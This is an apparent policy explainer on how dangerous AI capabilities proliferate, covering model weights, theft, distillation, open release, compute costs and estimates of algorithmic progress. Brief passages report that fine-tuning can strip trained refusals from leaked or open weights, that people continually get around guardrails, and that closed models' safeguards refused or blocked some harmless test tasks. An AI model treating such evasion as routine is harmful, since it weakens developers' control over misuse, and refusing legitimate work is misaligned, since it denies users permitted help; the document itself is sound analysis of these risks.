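# Falling training costs, model theft and the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

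## Building an AI model versus copying one

In AI governance, proliferation means the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first achieves it to other companies, governments, groups and individuals. Much of that spread is harmless, and some of it is the purpose of publishing research. It becomes a security problem when the capability can do serious harm, because each new holder could misuse it. AI capabilities spread in part because a finished model is a computer file, which costs almost nothing to copy compared with what it cost to create. Creating an equivalent model from scratch also gets cheaper each year as chips and training methods improve.

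### Weights, training and inference

The file holds the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers arranged in layers. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through one layer of weights after another and turns the result back into text. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that developers train a model by starting with weights that are often random and adjusting them repeatedly in response to data. For a chatbot, the first stage of training uses books, articles and text from the internet, and continues until the model predicts the next word well. A much smaller stage, fine-tuning, then uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Running the finished model to get answers, which is called inference, doesn't change the weights, so the same file can be used for any number of questions.

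The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the run cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of work on the H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. That much work would take 100,000 of these chips a little over three months.

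A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. According to Rescorla, the most capable models as of July 2026 were all closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights secret and customers send their requests to computers it controls. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer usually keeps the training procedure private. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good example because outsiders have measured what it takes to store and run it. In the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI described it as the first open model of that size and acknowledged that it trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI later trained K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is no larger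 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test drawn from Japanese financial certification exams.

Some of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding flaws in software is the clearest example. According to Rescorla, Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla wanted the list so it could repair the browser, but an attacker could use the same list to break into computers that run it. Developers can't easily leave this ability out. Rescorla points out that many capabilities of current models, including this one, come with general skill and need no special tuning, so a model that is good at reading and writing code will tend to be good at finding mistakes in it.

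### The economics of the first copy

Economists use the term "information good" for a product with large fixed costs of production and small variable costs of reproduction, as Varian (1997) described in *Versioning Information Goods*. A film studio, for example, spends its budget making the first copy, and the second costs almost nothing. Digital copies are also indistinguishable from the original, as *Bundling Information Goods* notes, so quality does not decline with repeated copying. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI, with substantial fixed costs of development and low costs of replication.

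Developing a frontier model costs more than its final training run, largely because the developer has to find out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and basic research.

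Once a model has been trained, copying it costs little. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, measured the Kimi K3 download at about 1.56 terabytes, which is consistent with 2.8 trillion weights stored at an average of about 4.5 bits each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives around 1 terabyte for the top open models. Either amount fits on a portable drive. Runpod, another company that rents out chips, says downloading Kimi K3 takes 20 to 30 minutes.

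Information goods are also non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's. If a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has a working model and may not notice the theft, whereas stolen uranium is missing from the store. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that although use does not deplete a trained model, every answer needs chips, so hardware limits how much work any one holder can get out of it.

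Finally, the producer of an information good has trouble keeping others from using it. AI developers have less trouble than film studios, because they can sell answers without handing over the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies trained weights as "excludable until leaked", and a leak is very hard to reverse. Barnett explains that this is because developers train frontier models on many chips at once, with many copies of the weights, and save further copies along the way. Even a developer that had deleted every copy would have no known way of proving it to another government. Exclusion can also fail without a leak. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) observes that AI companies train on material scraped from other people, some of it pirated, and that rival companies then try to train on the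 outputs of the leading models.

Unlike a leaked film, which mainly costs the studio revenue, a leaked model that finds software flaws does much of its harm to people who had no part in making, selling or stealing it. The developer's commercial incentive to guard the model's weights therefore reflects its own losses but little of the harm to others.

### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

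Barnett writes that a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* records that Meta used 16,384 H100s, a number within Barnett's range, to train its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Epoch AI puts the number of chips needed to run each copy of a frontier model at a few dozen.

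Kimi K3 shows what "a few" means in practice. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running AI models, reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Hyperstack ran it on 32 of the older H100s, at $64 an hour. Runpod rents out a server with eight B300s for $71.92 an hour, or about $52,000 for a month of continuous use. At that rate, renting the server for nearly 800 years would cost as much as the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

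Running the model takes at least eight of these data-centre chips, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more for serving it efficiently. The number of chips affects the danger because a model can do more work with more hardware. Someone with one server could search a few programs for flaws, but searching a large share of the world's software would take a great many servers.

In Epoch AI's formula, a model's output is proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *T* is the compute spent on training the model, *I* is the compute spent on running it, and *c* is a constant. Doubling the running compute doubles the output. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times the running compute to produce as much. This trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Within that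 range, an actor with a weaker model can make up part of the difference by running it for longer or on more chips. An actor who obtains the weights of a heavily trained model has to pay only for *I*, because someone else has already paid for *T*.

The gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it makes timing important for a government that wants to control a dangerous capability. Frontier training takes place in a small number of very large data centres, which are comparatively easy to find, but a trained model can run at any site with a suitable server. Barnett concludes that training is much easier to restrain than inference, and that never training a dangerous model would cost far less than containing one afterwards. He adds that the sharp division between training and inference is a feature of current methods and could blur.

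### Four ways to obtain an existing capability

Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can get it by training their own model, distilling an existing one, stealing one, or downloading one that has been openly released.

Retraining means building a comparable model from scratch. The actor needs money, thousands of chips, training data and skilled staff, and ends up with a model that the original developer cannot control. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. Latecomers have a large advantage because they can skip many of the experiments if they learn which ones succeeded. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that this route stays open even if the leading developers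 share nothing, because the cost of matching them keeps falling.

In distillation, the actor trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A customer account may be enough to get those answers, but the actor also needs some chips and staff for a smaller training run. The actor ends up with its own weights, which reproduce part of the stronger model's ability, while the original weights stay on the developer's computers.

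To steal a model, a thief needs access to the developer's systems, either by breaking in or through an insider, and hardware to run the model. The thief needs no training cluster or research team, and ends up with the same model the developer has. Barnett also considers the developer a possible culprit, because a company required by an agreement to lock its weights inside secure hardware would find it much easier than any outsider to extract them.

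Open release is the easiest route for a later actor, who needs only an internet connection, storage and a rented server to obtain and run the developer's own weights. The developer alone decides whether to release them, and cannot reverse that decision. According to Heim and Pilz, publishing the weights irreversibly spreads the capability to a broad range of actors, whereas a developer can limit and adjust access through a product or a controlled service.

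### Holding the weights and using a service

All four routes end with the actor in possession of a set of weights, whereas an ordinary customer sends requests to the company's computers, which return the answers. The company can therefore refuse a customer's request, keep a record of what each customer asks for, look for suspicious patterns and close the account.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, includes a small measurement of such refusals. Moonshot AI ran several models through its in-house set of 80 programming tasks, some of which concern cybersecurity and safety. Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and on 13 others its service fell back to a different model. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguard activated on 10 tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused three. These were test exercises, not attacks, so the results show that safeguards also catch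 harmless requests. A company that sees only a request to probe a program for weaknesses often cannot tell a defender from an intruder, so it turns some honest customers away.

The controls are also only modestly effective, according to Rescorla, who describes a continuing arms race between the people who build such guardrails and the people who get around them. But a company that discovers a way around its guardrail can close it the same day for every customer and cut off whoever used it.

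None of this applies to someone who has the weights. They can run the model on machines of their choosing, where the developer cannot see requests or close an account. They can also train it further. Rescorla notes that fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, so a developer that trains its model to decline certain requests before release cannot be sure it will keep declining them. The holder still needs hardware. The owner of a rented server could in principle end the contract, but someone who owns eight suitable chips does not face even that constraint.

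## How falling training costs spread a capability

Retraining a model from scratch gets cheaper every year. The usual account of how this spreads capabilities began with research on data efficiency. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn more from each example. They concluded that firms with little data would benefit but would not necessarily catch up with firms that have a lot, because every firm would benefit at once.

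If more training examples always improve a system's performance, an efficiency improvement lets a given number of examples produce performance that used to require more. Anyone who keeps using the same number of examples gets a better system, which Tucker and colleagues call the performance effect. Anyone satisfied with the old performance can reach it with fewer examples, which they call the access effect. They illustrate the danger with deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people. A method that needed thousands of hours of footage would do much less damage than a 2019 system that could work from as few as 32 frames.

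*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) applies the same reasoning to developers' spending on training compute.

### From dollars to capability

Money turns into capability in two steps. A budget buys operations, and training methods turn those operations into performance. In a longer version of the paper from 2023, Pilz and colleagues write this as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. If hardware and methods both act as simple multipliers, the input to training becomes

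*E* = *B* × *h* × *a*

where *B* is the budget in dollars, *h* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *a* is algorithmic efficiency compared with the methods of some starting year. *E* is known as effective compute. Doubling *a* does as much for the model as doubling the number of chips. Capability is some function of *E* that rises as *E* rises.

Suppose that a capability requires effective compute *E*ₓ. Its price is then *E*ₓ / (*h* × *a*), so if chips (*h*) and methods (*a*) each become twice as good, the price falls by three-quarters, which is the access effect. A developer that keeps its budget the same gets four times the effective compute and a more capable model, which is the performance effect. Both effects depend on *h* × *a*, so a discovery that lets a small developer afford the capability usually improves the largest developers' models as well.

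Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is a direct technical measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and it tends to improve smoothly. A capability is something the model can do, such as solving coding problems, and it can appear abruptly as performance improves.

### Capability X reaches three groups

To show who gains access and when, Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI tools into their products, can afford significant training runs but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. They assume that every group keeps its budget constant and benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that "Capability X" appears in any model that passes a certain level of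 performance.

The numbers in this example are invented. The three groups spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on a training run, and *h* × *a* starts at 1 and rises a hundredfold each period. Each model's score is the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute, so a tenfold increase adds one point. Capability X needs a score of 11, and a more dangerous Capability Y needs 13.

| Period | Large investor ($1 billion) | Secondary actor ($10 million) | Compute-limited actor ($100,000) |
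|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 (X) | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 (X and Y) | 11 (X) | 9 |
| 3 | 15 (X and Y) | 13 (X and Y) | 11 (X) |

At the start, nobody can train a model with Capability X. The large investor gets it in period 1, the secondary actor in period 2 and the compute-limited actor in period 3. By the time the secondary actor has X, the large investor has moved on to Capability Y. Heim and Pilz also illustrate this pattern in their summary of the work.

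The large investor stays two points ahead of the secondary actor throughout. The difference between their scores is log(*B*₁ × *h* × *a*) − log(*B*₂ × *h* × *a*), which equals log(*B*₁ / *B*₂) because *h* and *a* cancel. A fixed ratio of budgets therefore leaves a constant gap, however cheap training becomes. The secondary actor also reaches any given score after a constant delay, equal to log(*B*₁ / *B*₂) divided by the logarithm of the factor by which *h* × *a* grows each year. If that product grew fourfold a year, an actor with a hundredth of the large investor's budget would reach the same score a little over three years later.

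Some evidence suggests that capability does grow with the logarithm of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each model. The method used no information about dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Training compute grew exponentially over the same years, so its logarithm also rose along a straight line. This evidence is indirect, and a single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted and worse on one that involved images.

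A constant gap on this scale can make a large practical difference. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number predicts a model's time horizon fairly well. The time horizon is the length of tasks a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. By their formula, a lead of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. When the follower can complete one-hour tasks, the leader can complete tasks of nearly eight hours, and when the follower reaches ten hours, the leader is at about 76.

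### What changes the size of the lead

Some models become valuable only once their performance passes a threshold. Language models trained with little compute struggle to produce coherent sentences, but above some level of compute they write well enough to run a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues expect the developer that first crosses such a threshold to face little or no competition until costs fall further. Tucker and colleagues similarly note that self-driving cars have little mass-market value until they are good enough. An efficiency gain that lifts only a few firms over the threshold could concentrate that market, at least for a time.

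Performance ceilings help followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders can barely improve while the access effect brings others up to the same level. An application can also set a ceiling, even if the technology could still improve. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

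But a system that scores close to 100% can still have much room to improve. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly with probability *p*. On average, it completes *p* / (1 − *p*) tasks before its first error, so raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the average from 99 tasks to 999. For work that one mistake can ruin, such as a long computer intrusion, the leader's extra fraction of a percentage point could be a large advantage.

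Ceilings on performance matter less in competition, because a small advantage can win most of the reward in financial trading, litigation or the fight for an audience's attention. Tucker and colleagues note that an improvement available to everyone does not change who ranks first, so it has no effect on a market where only rank counts. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building a model into products that people already use. That protects their revenue but does not stop another actor from training a dangerous model.

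### Where the assumptions fail

The three-group example assumes that budgets stay constant, that all groups have equal access to better methods, and that no group has access to anyone else's models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds.

Leaders' training budgets have grown quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the large investor in the table raised its spending tenfold each period, its scores would be 9, 12, 15 and 18, and its lead over the secondary actor would grow by one point each period. It would reach Capability X sooner, but the secondary actor's scores would stay as they are in the table, so that actor would still reach X in period 2. Growing budgets therefore lengthen the leader's head start, the time when only the first developers and those they choose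 have a capability, because it begins earlier and ends at the same time.

Keeping methods secret does postpone it, because secrecy gives followers a lower *a*. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Some published methods also help small developers less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

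The assumption that actors use only models they have trained themselves makes the spread look slower than it is. In the table, the compute-limited actor gets Capability X two periods after the large investor. The wait would fall to one period if the secondary actor published its model's weights, and to almost nothing if the large investor did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the most capable open-weight models have been about four months behind the most capable closed models since January 2026. For an actor with little money, the budget of a developer that publishes the weights of capable models may therefore matter more than its own.

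In the model, capability also depends mainly on compute, although retraining takes skilled staff and data as well. In some fields, though, a dangerous capability may not need a large budget even at first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could contribute to biological weapons, and large investors would not necessarily be the first to build such tools.

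### Whether cheap models catch up

Some researchers doubt that the lead lasts at all. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that never has more than $1,000 for a training run. Both get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and both use methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An established formula links it to effective compute:

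*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *E*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the one before. As both developers' effective compute grows, their losses approach 1.7. With these numbers, if both start at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. By then the frontier developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek one. Under an older version of the formula, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

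Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models and found mixed evidence. Their data support convergence more strongly for people who pay to use models than for people who train them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had moved much closer to the best at any price. For training budgets, the researchers had only a model's size as a rough stand-in for its compute, and by that measure the gap to the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

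Gundlach and colleagues also limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. The formula has a floor because a model can learn only so much from that text. They are uncertain whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, since these models can acquire skills they couldn't learn by imitating humans. They are also not confident that it holds in adversarial settings, where one side can win by finding the few situations its opponent handles badly.

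A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that when a measure of performance has an upper limit, a developer on a fixed budget eventually closes the gap, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log *E*), which itself grows extremely slowly. This result is subject to a mild condition on the shape of the curve. The logarithm in the three-group example grows much faster than log(log *E*), so when the leader's budget grows exponentially, the gap on that scale widens by the same amount every year.

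A chess program's performance can be measured against people or against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so extra compute adds almost nothing to a program's win rate against people. In a match between two programs, however, the stronger one can still win, and playing strength may keep rising with compute for a long time.

Fogelson and colleagues' stylised projection for AI agents shows the same split. A frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the fixed-budget developer then follows the frontier's path at about 55% of its speed. After five years, the frontier model has a projected 96% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, compared with 69% for the fixed-budget model. After ten years, both chances exceed 97%, but the frontier model's time horizon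 is about 14,000 hours and the fixed-budget model's is about 67. Fogelson and colleagues do not offer these figures as forecasts, but they show how one set of models can support opposite conclusions about whether followers are catching up.

### Why cheaper training has not reduced spending

In early 2025, many commentators expected more efficient training to reduce demand for AI chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 performed as well as or better than Meta's Llama 3 405B. The commentators reasoned that developers would buy fewer chips if they needed less compute to reach the same performance.

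Epoch AI argued that AI developers would buy more computing power as training became more efficient. Better methods raise the return on a large training run, so leading developers have a reason to make their runs even larger. Cheaper AI services also attract new customers, especially where AI can replace something more expensive, such as human labour. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared this with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource such as coal more efficiently increases its total consumption. Epoch AI considers the comparison misleading, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers consumption on balance. The effect on AI's share of total spending depends on how readily buyers switch to AI from other goods and services when its price falls, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1,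 a lower price raises AI's share, and when it is below 1, the share falls.

As computing got cheaper, computers' share of US economic output rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. It then declined as the market filled up, even though computing kept getting cheaper. AI has so far resembled the period before 2000. Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while training methods were improving rapidly. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't necessarily reduce spending, but we can't tell how much of the increase it caused, since investors had other reasons to expect profits from AI.

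Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose by about 70% a year after GPT-4 came out and approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by the first four of these companies at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. These sums are a poor guide to training budgets. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It also doubts that the pace of spending growth can last. It argues that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that further scaling would require construction to accelerate, which would take dramatic economic changes.

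The meek-models argument already assumes that leaders' budgets grow 3.6-fold a year, so higher spending by leaders does not refute it. When Gundlach and colleagues let that growth slow or stop after five years, the gap in loss hardly changed. Spending has a much larger effect on measures without an upper limit, where extra compute keeps widening the leader's lead. Higher spending could also slow followers if heavy demand made chips more expensive, which would lower *h*. This is a realistic possibility, since Epoch AI found in June 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

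### When the danger does not depend on the lead

The argument over convergence is about the gap between leaders and followers, but many harms depend on whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give as examples a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Once a model can do one of these things, further improvement may add little to the harm.

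The cost of reaching a capability of this kind is *E*ₓ / (*h* × *a*), which does not depend on the leader's budget. The compute-limited actor in the table reaches Capability X in period 3 whether the large investor's score is 15 or 25. In both the models that predict a lasting lead and those that predict convergence, an actor with a fixed budget eventually crosses the threshold, as long as followers keep benefiting from better chips and methods, even at a slower rate than the leaders.

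Tucker and colleagues observe that each additional actor with a capability raises the chance that one of them is malicious. If each actor had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% with five actors and over 99% with 500. Real actors are neither identical nor independent, and a small group may lack the other materials or skills that an attack requires. Still, a risk that seems tolerable while a few companies hold a capability can become intolerable as more actors acquire it.

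Better-funded actors may keep a lasting advantage in some areas even as training costs fall. Fogelson and colleagues note that the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender may all keep growing with compute. Better-funded actors could use their advantage to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A similar lead may not be enough in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

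## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

How soon an actor with a small budget can retrain a dangerous model depends on how fast operations per dollar (*h*) and algorithmic efficiency (*a*) grow. Researchers know the growth of *h* fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The improvement was uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar long-run rate of 1.5× a year over six decades.

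The growth of *a* is far less certain. Researchers usually report it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. At 3× a year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 10²⁴ the year after. Barnett puts the published estimates at 3× to 60× a year.

### Matching a model and surpassing it

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If the first model to pass a hard exam took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a model trained a year later passes it with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was 10× that year. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than larger training runs.

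Catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because the earlier model and the later one that matches it both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how a model that nobody trained would have performed. In a February 2026 guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4 scaled up tenfold with the techniques of its time. Researchers can't determine from data on existing models how good that model would have been.

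*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The best score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for lucky guesses, rose from about 30% for Llama 2 70B to about 85% for GPT-4.5, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. The extra compute was enough to explain the whole rise.

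At a low score, better methods made much more difference. Among major developers, the smallest training run that produced a score of 15% shrank by a factor of 50 over roughly two years, or about 7× a year. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it shrank by a factor of about 8,000, or about 90× a year. The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates, but the general pattern held when the researchers left those models out.

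Distillation is one reason for the difference. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, but Ho points out that it doesn't give a developer capabilities beyond those its largest training runs have already reached.

The spread of a dangerous capability depends on the rate of catch-up progress, because many harms require only a fixed level of ability. Gains from any shortcut count towards this rate, even distillation, which relies on a stronger model that someone else paid to train. The rate of progress at the frontier is more useful for forecasting when the leading developers will reach a new capability.

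### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simpler way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and plot these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the yearly rate of progress.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of image classification fell. Their standard was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

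How fast the cost falls depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months for labelling 60% of the images correctly and about 20 days for 88%, which was close to the best anyone had achieved. Early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach 88%, so nearly all of the calculated gain comes from better methods. A dangerous capability that a model has only just reached is more like the 88% case, and its cost may fall unusually fast at first.

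This method has few data points for language models. In an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues sorted models into ten narrow, overlapping bands of capability, each containing six to twelve models. In each band, they fitted a line only to the models that used less compute than any earlier one. The estimated fall in compute ranged from 2× to 400× a year across the bands, with a median of about 10×.

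A single pair of models can give an absurd estimate of how fast training compute requirements fall. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The two companies probably differed in training efficiency all along, so the gap between their models is weak evidence of what anyone learned in that month.

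The highest widely cited figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a median of 16× a year across levels, halving every 2.9 months. An average using Scher's subjective weights gave about 60× a year, or a halving every two months.

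The gap between 16× and 60× comes from a few very steep lines. One capability level gave a rate of about 30,000× a year, which Ho treats as an obviously dubious outlier. The median is therefore the safer of Scher's two results. After taking other studies into account, Scher expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Poor data can make the measured rate too high or too low. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it or leave the model out. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. If they tune newer models more heavily, a cheap new model may match an older one's score but not its usefulness, and the measured rate will be too high. Ho thinks this is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some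 of what they learn to other tasks.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and part of their score comes from this extra inference. A plot of training compute alone therefore understates the compute needed to reach that score. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason.

### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit a formula to all the data at once. The formula links capability to training compute and release date, and researchers choose the constants that best fit their collection of models. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classification between 2012 and 2022, and found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a reduction of about 2.5× per year, with a range of 1.4× to 8×.

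*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to text. It measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted passages from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of texts. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7× fall each year, which later writers usually round to 3×. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and now gives 1.5× to 64× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the older, narrower range, citing a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2–6× a year.

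The later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses a simpler formula, in which *F* is training compute:

capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, ln *F* can fall by Δ*b* / *k* without loss of capability, so the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*). With *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, the requirement falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

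To find *k*, the researchers needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. They had only three such groups, each with four models from Meta. The LLaMA 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20×. Across the three groups, the uncertainty ranged from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

Other reasonable choices changed the answer about as much. When Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from every model with known training compute, the rate fell to 2.7×. An ordinary regression on compute and release date raised it to 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The estimates are this sensitive because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which leaves a regression little basis for separating their effects.

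A statistical model can also be wrong because of what its formula leaves out. Ho acknowledges that one of his papers treated all developers as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

Both methods miss much of the progress in post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training includes fine-tuning and trial-and-error practice on problems with checkable answers. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it. Later studies capture some of its effect because it raises the scores they use, but developers publish too little about how much compute post-training takes for anyone to work out a reliable trend. The omission is serious because an Epoch AI analysis from 2025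 found that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on tests of science and mathematics.

### Weighing the estimates

Several well-known estimates lie close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three: the 2024 study's halving every eight months or so, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and 3× from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 study measured the compute for pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running finished models.

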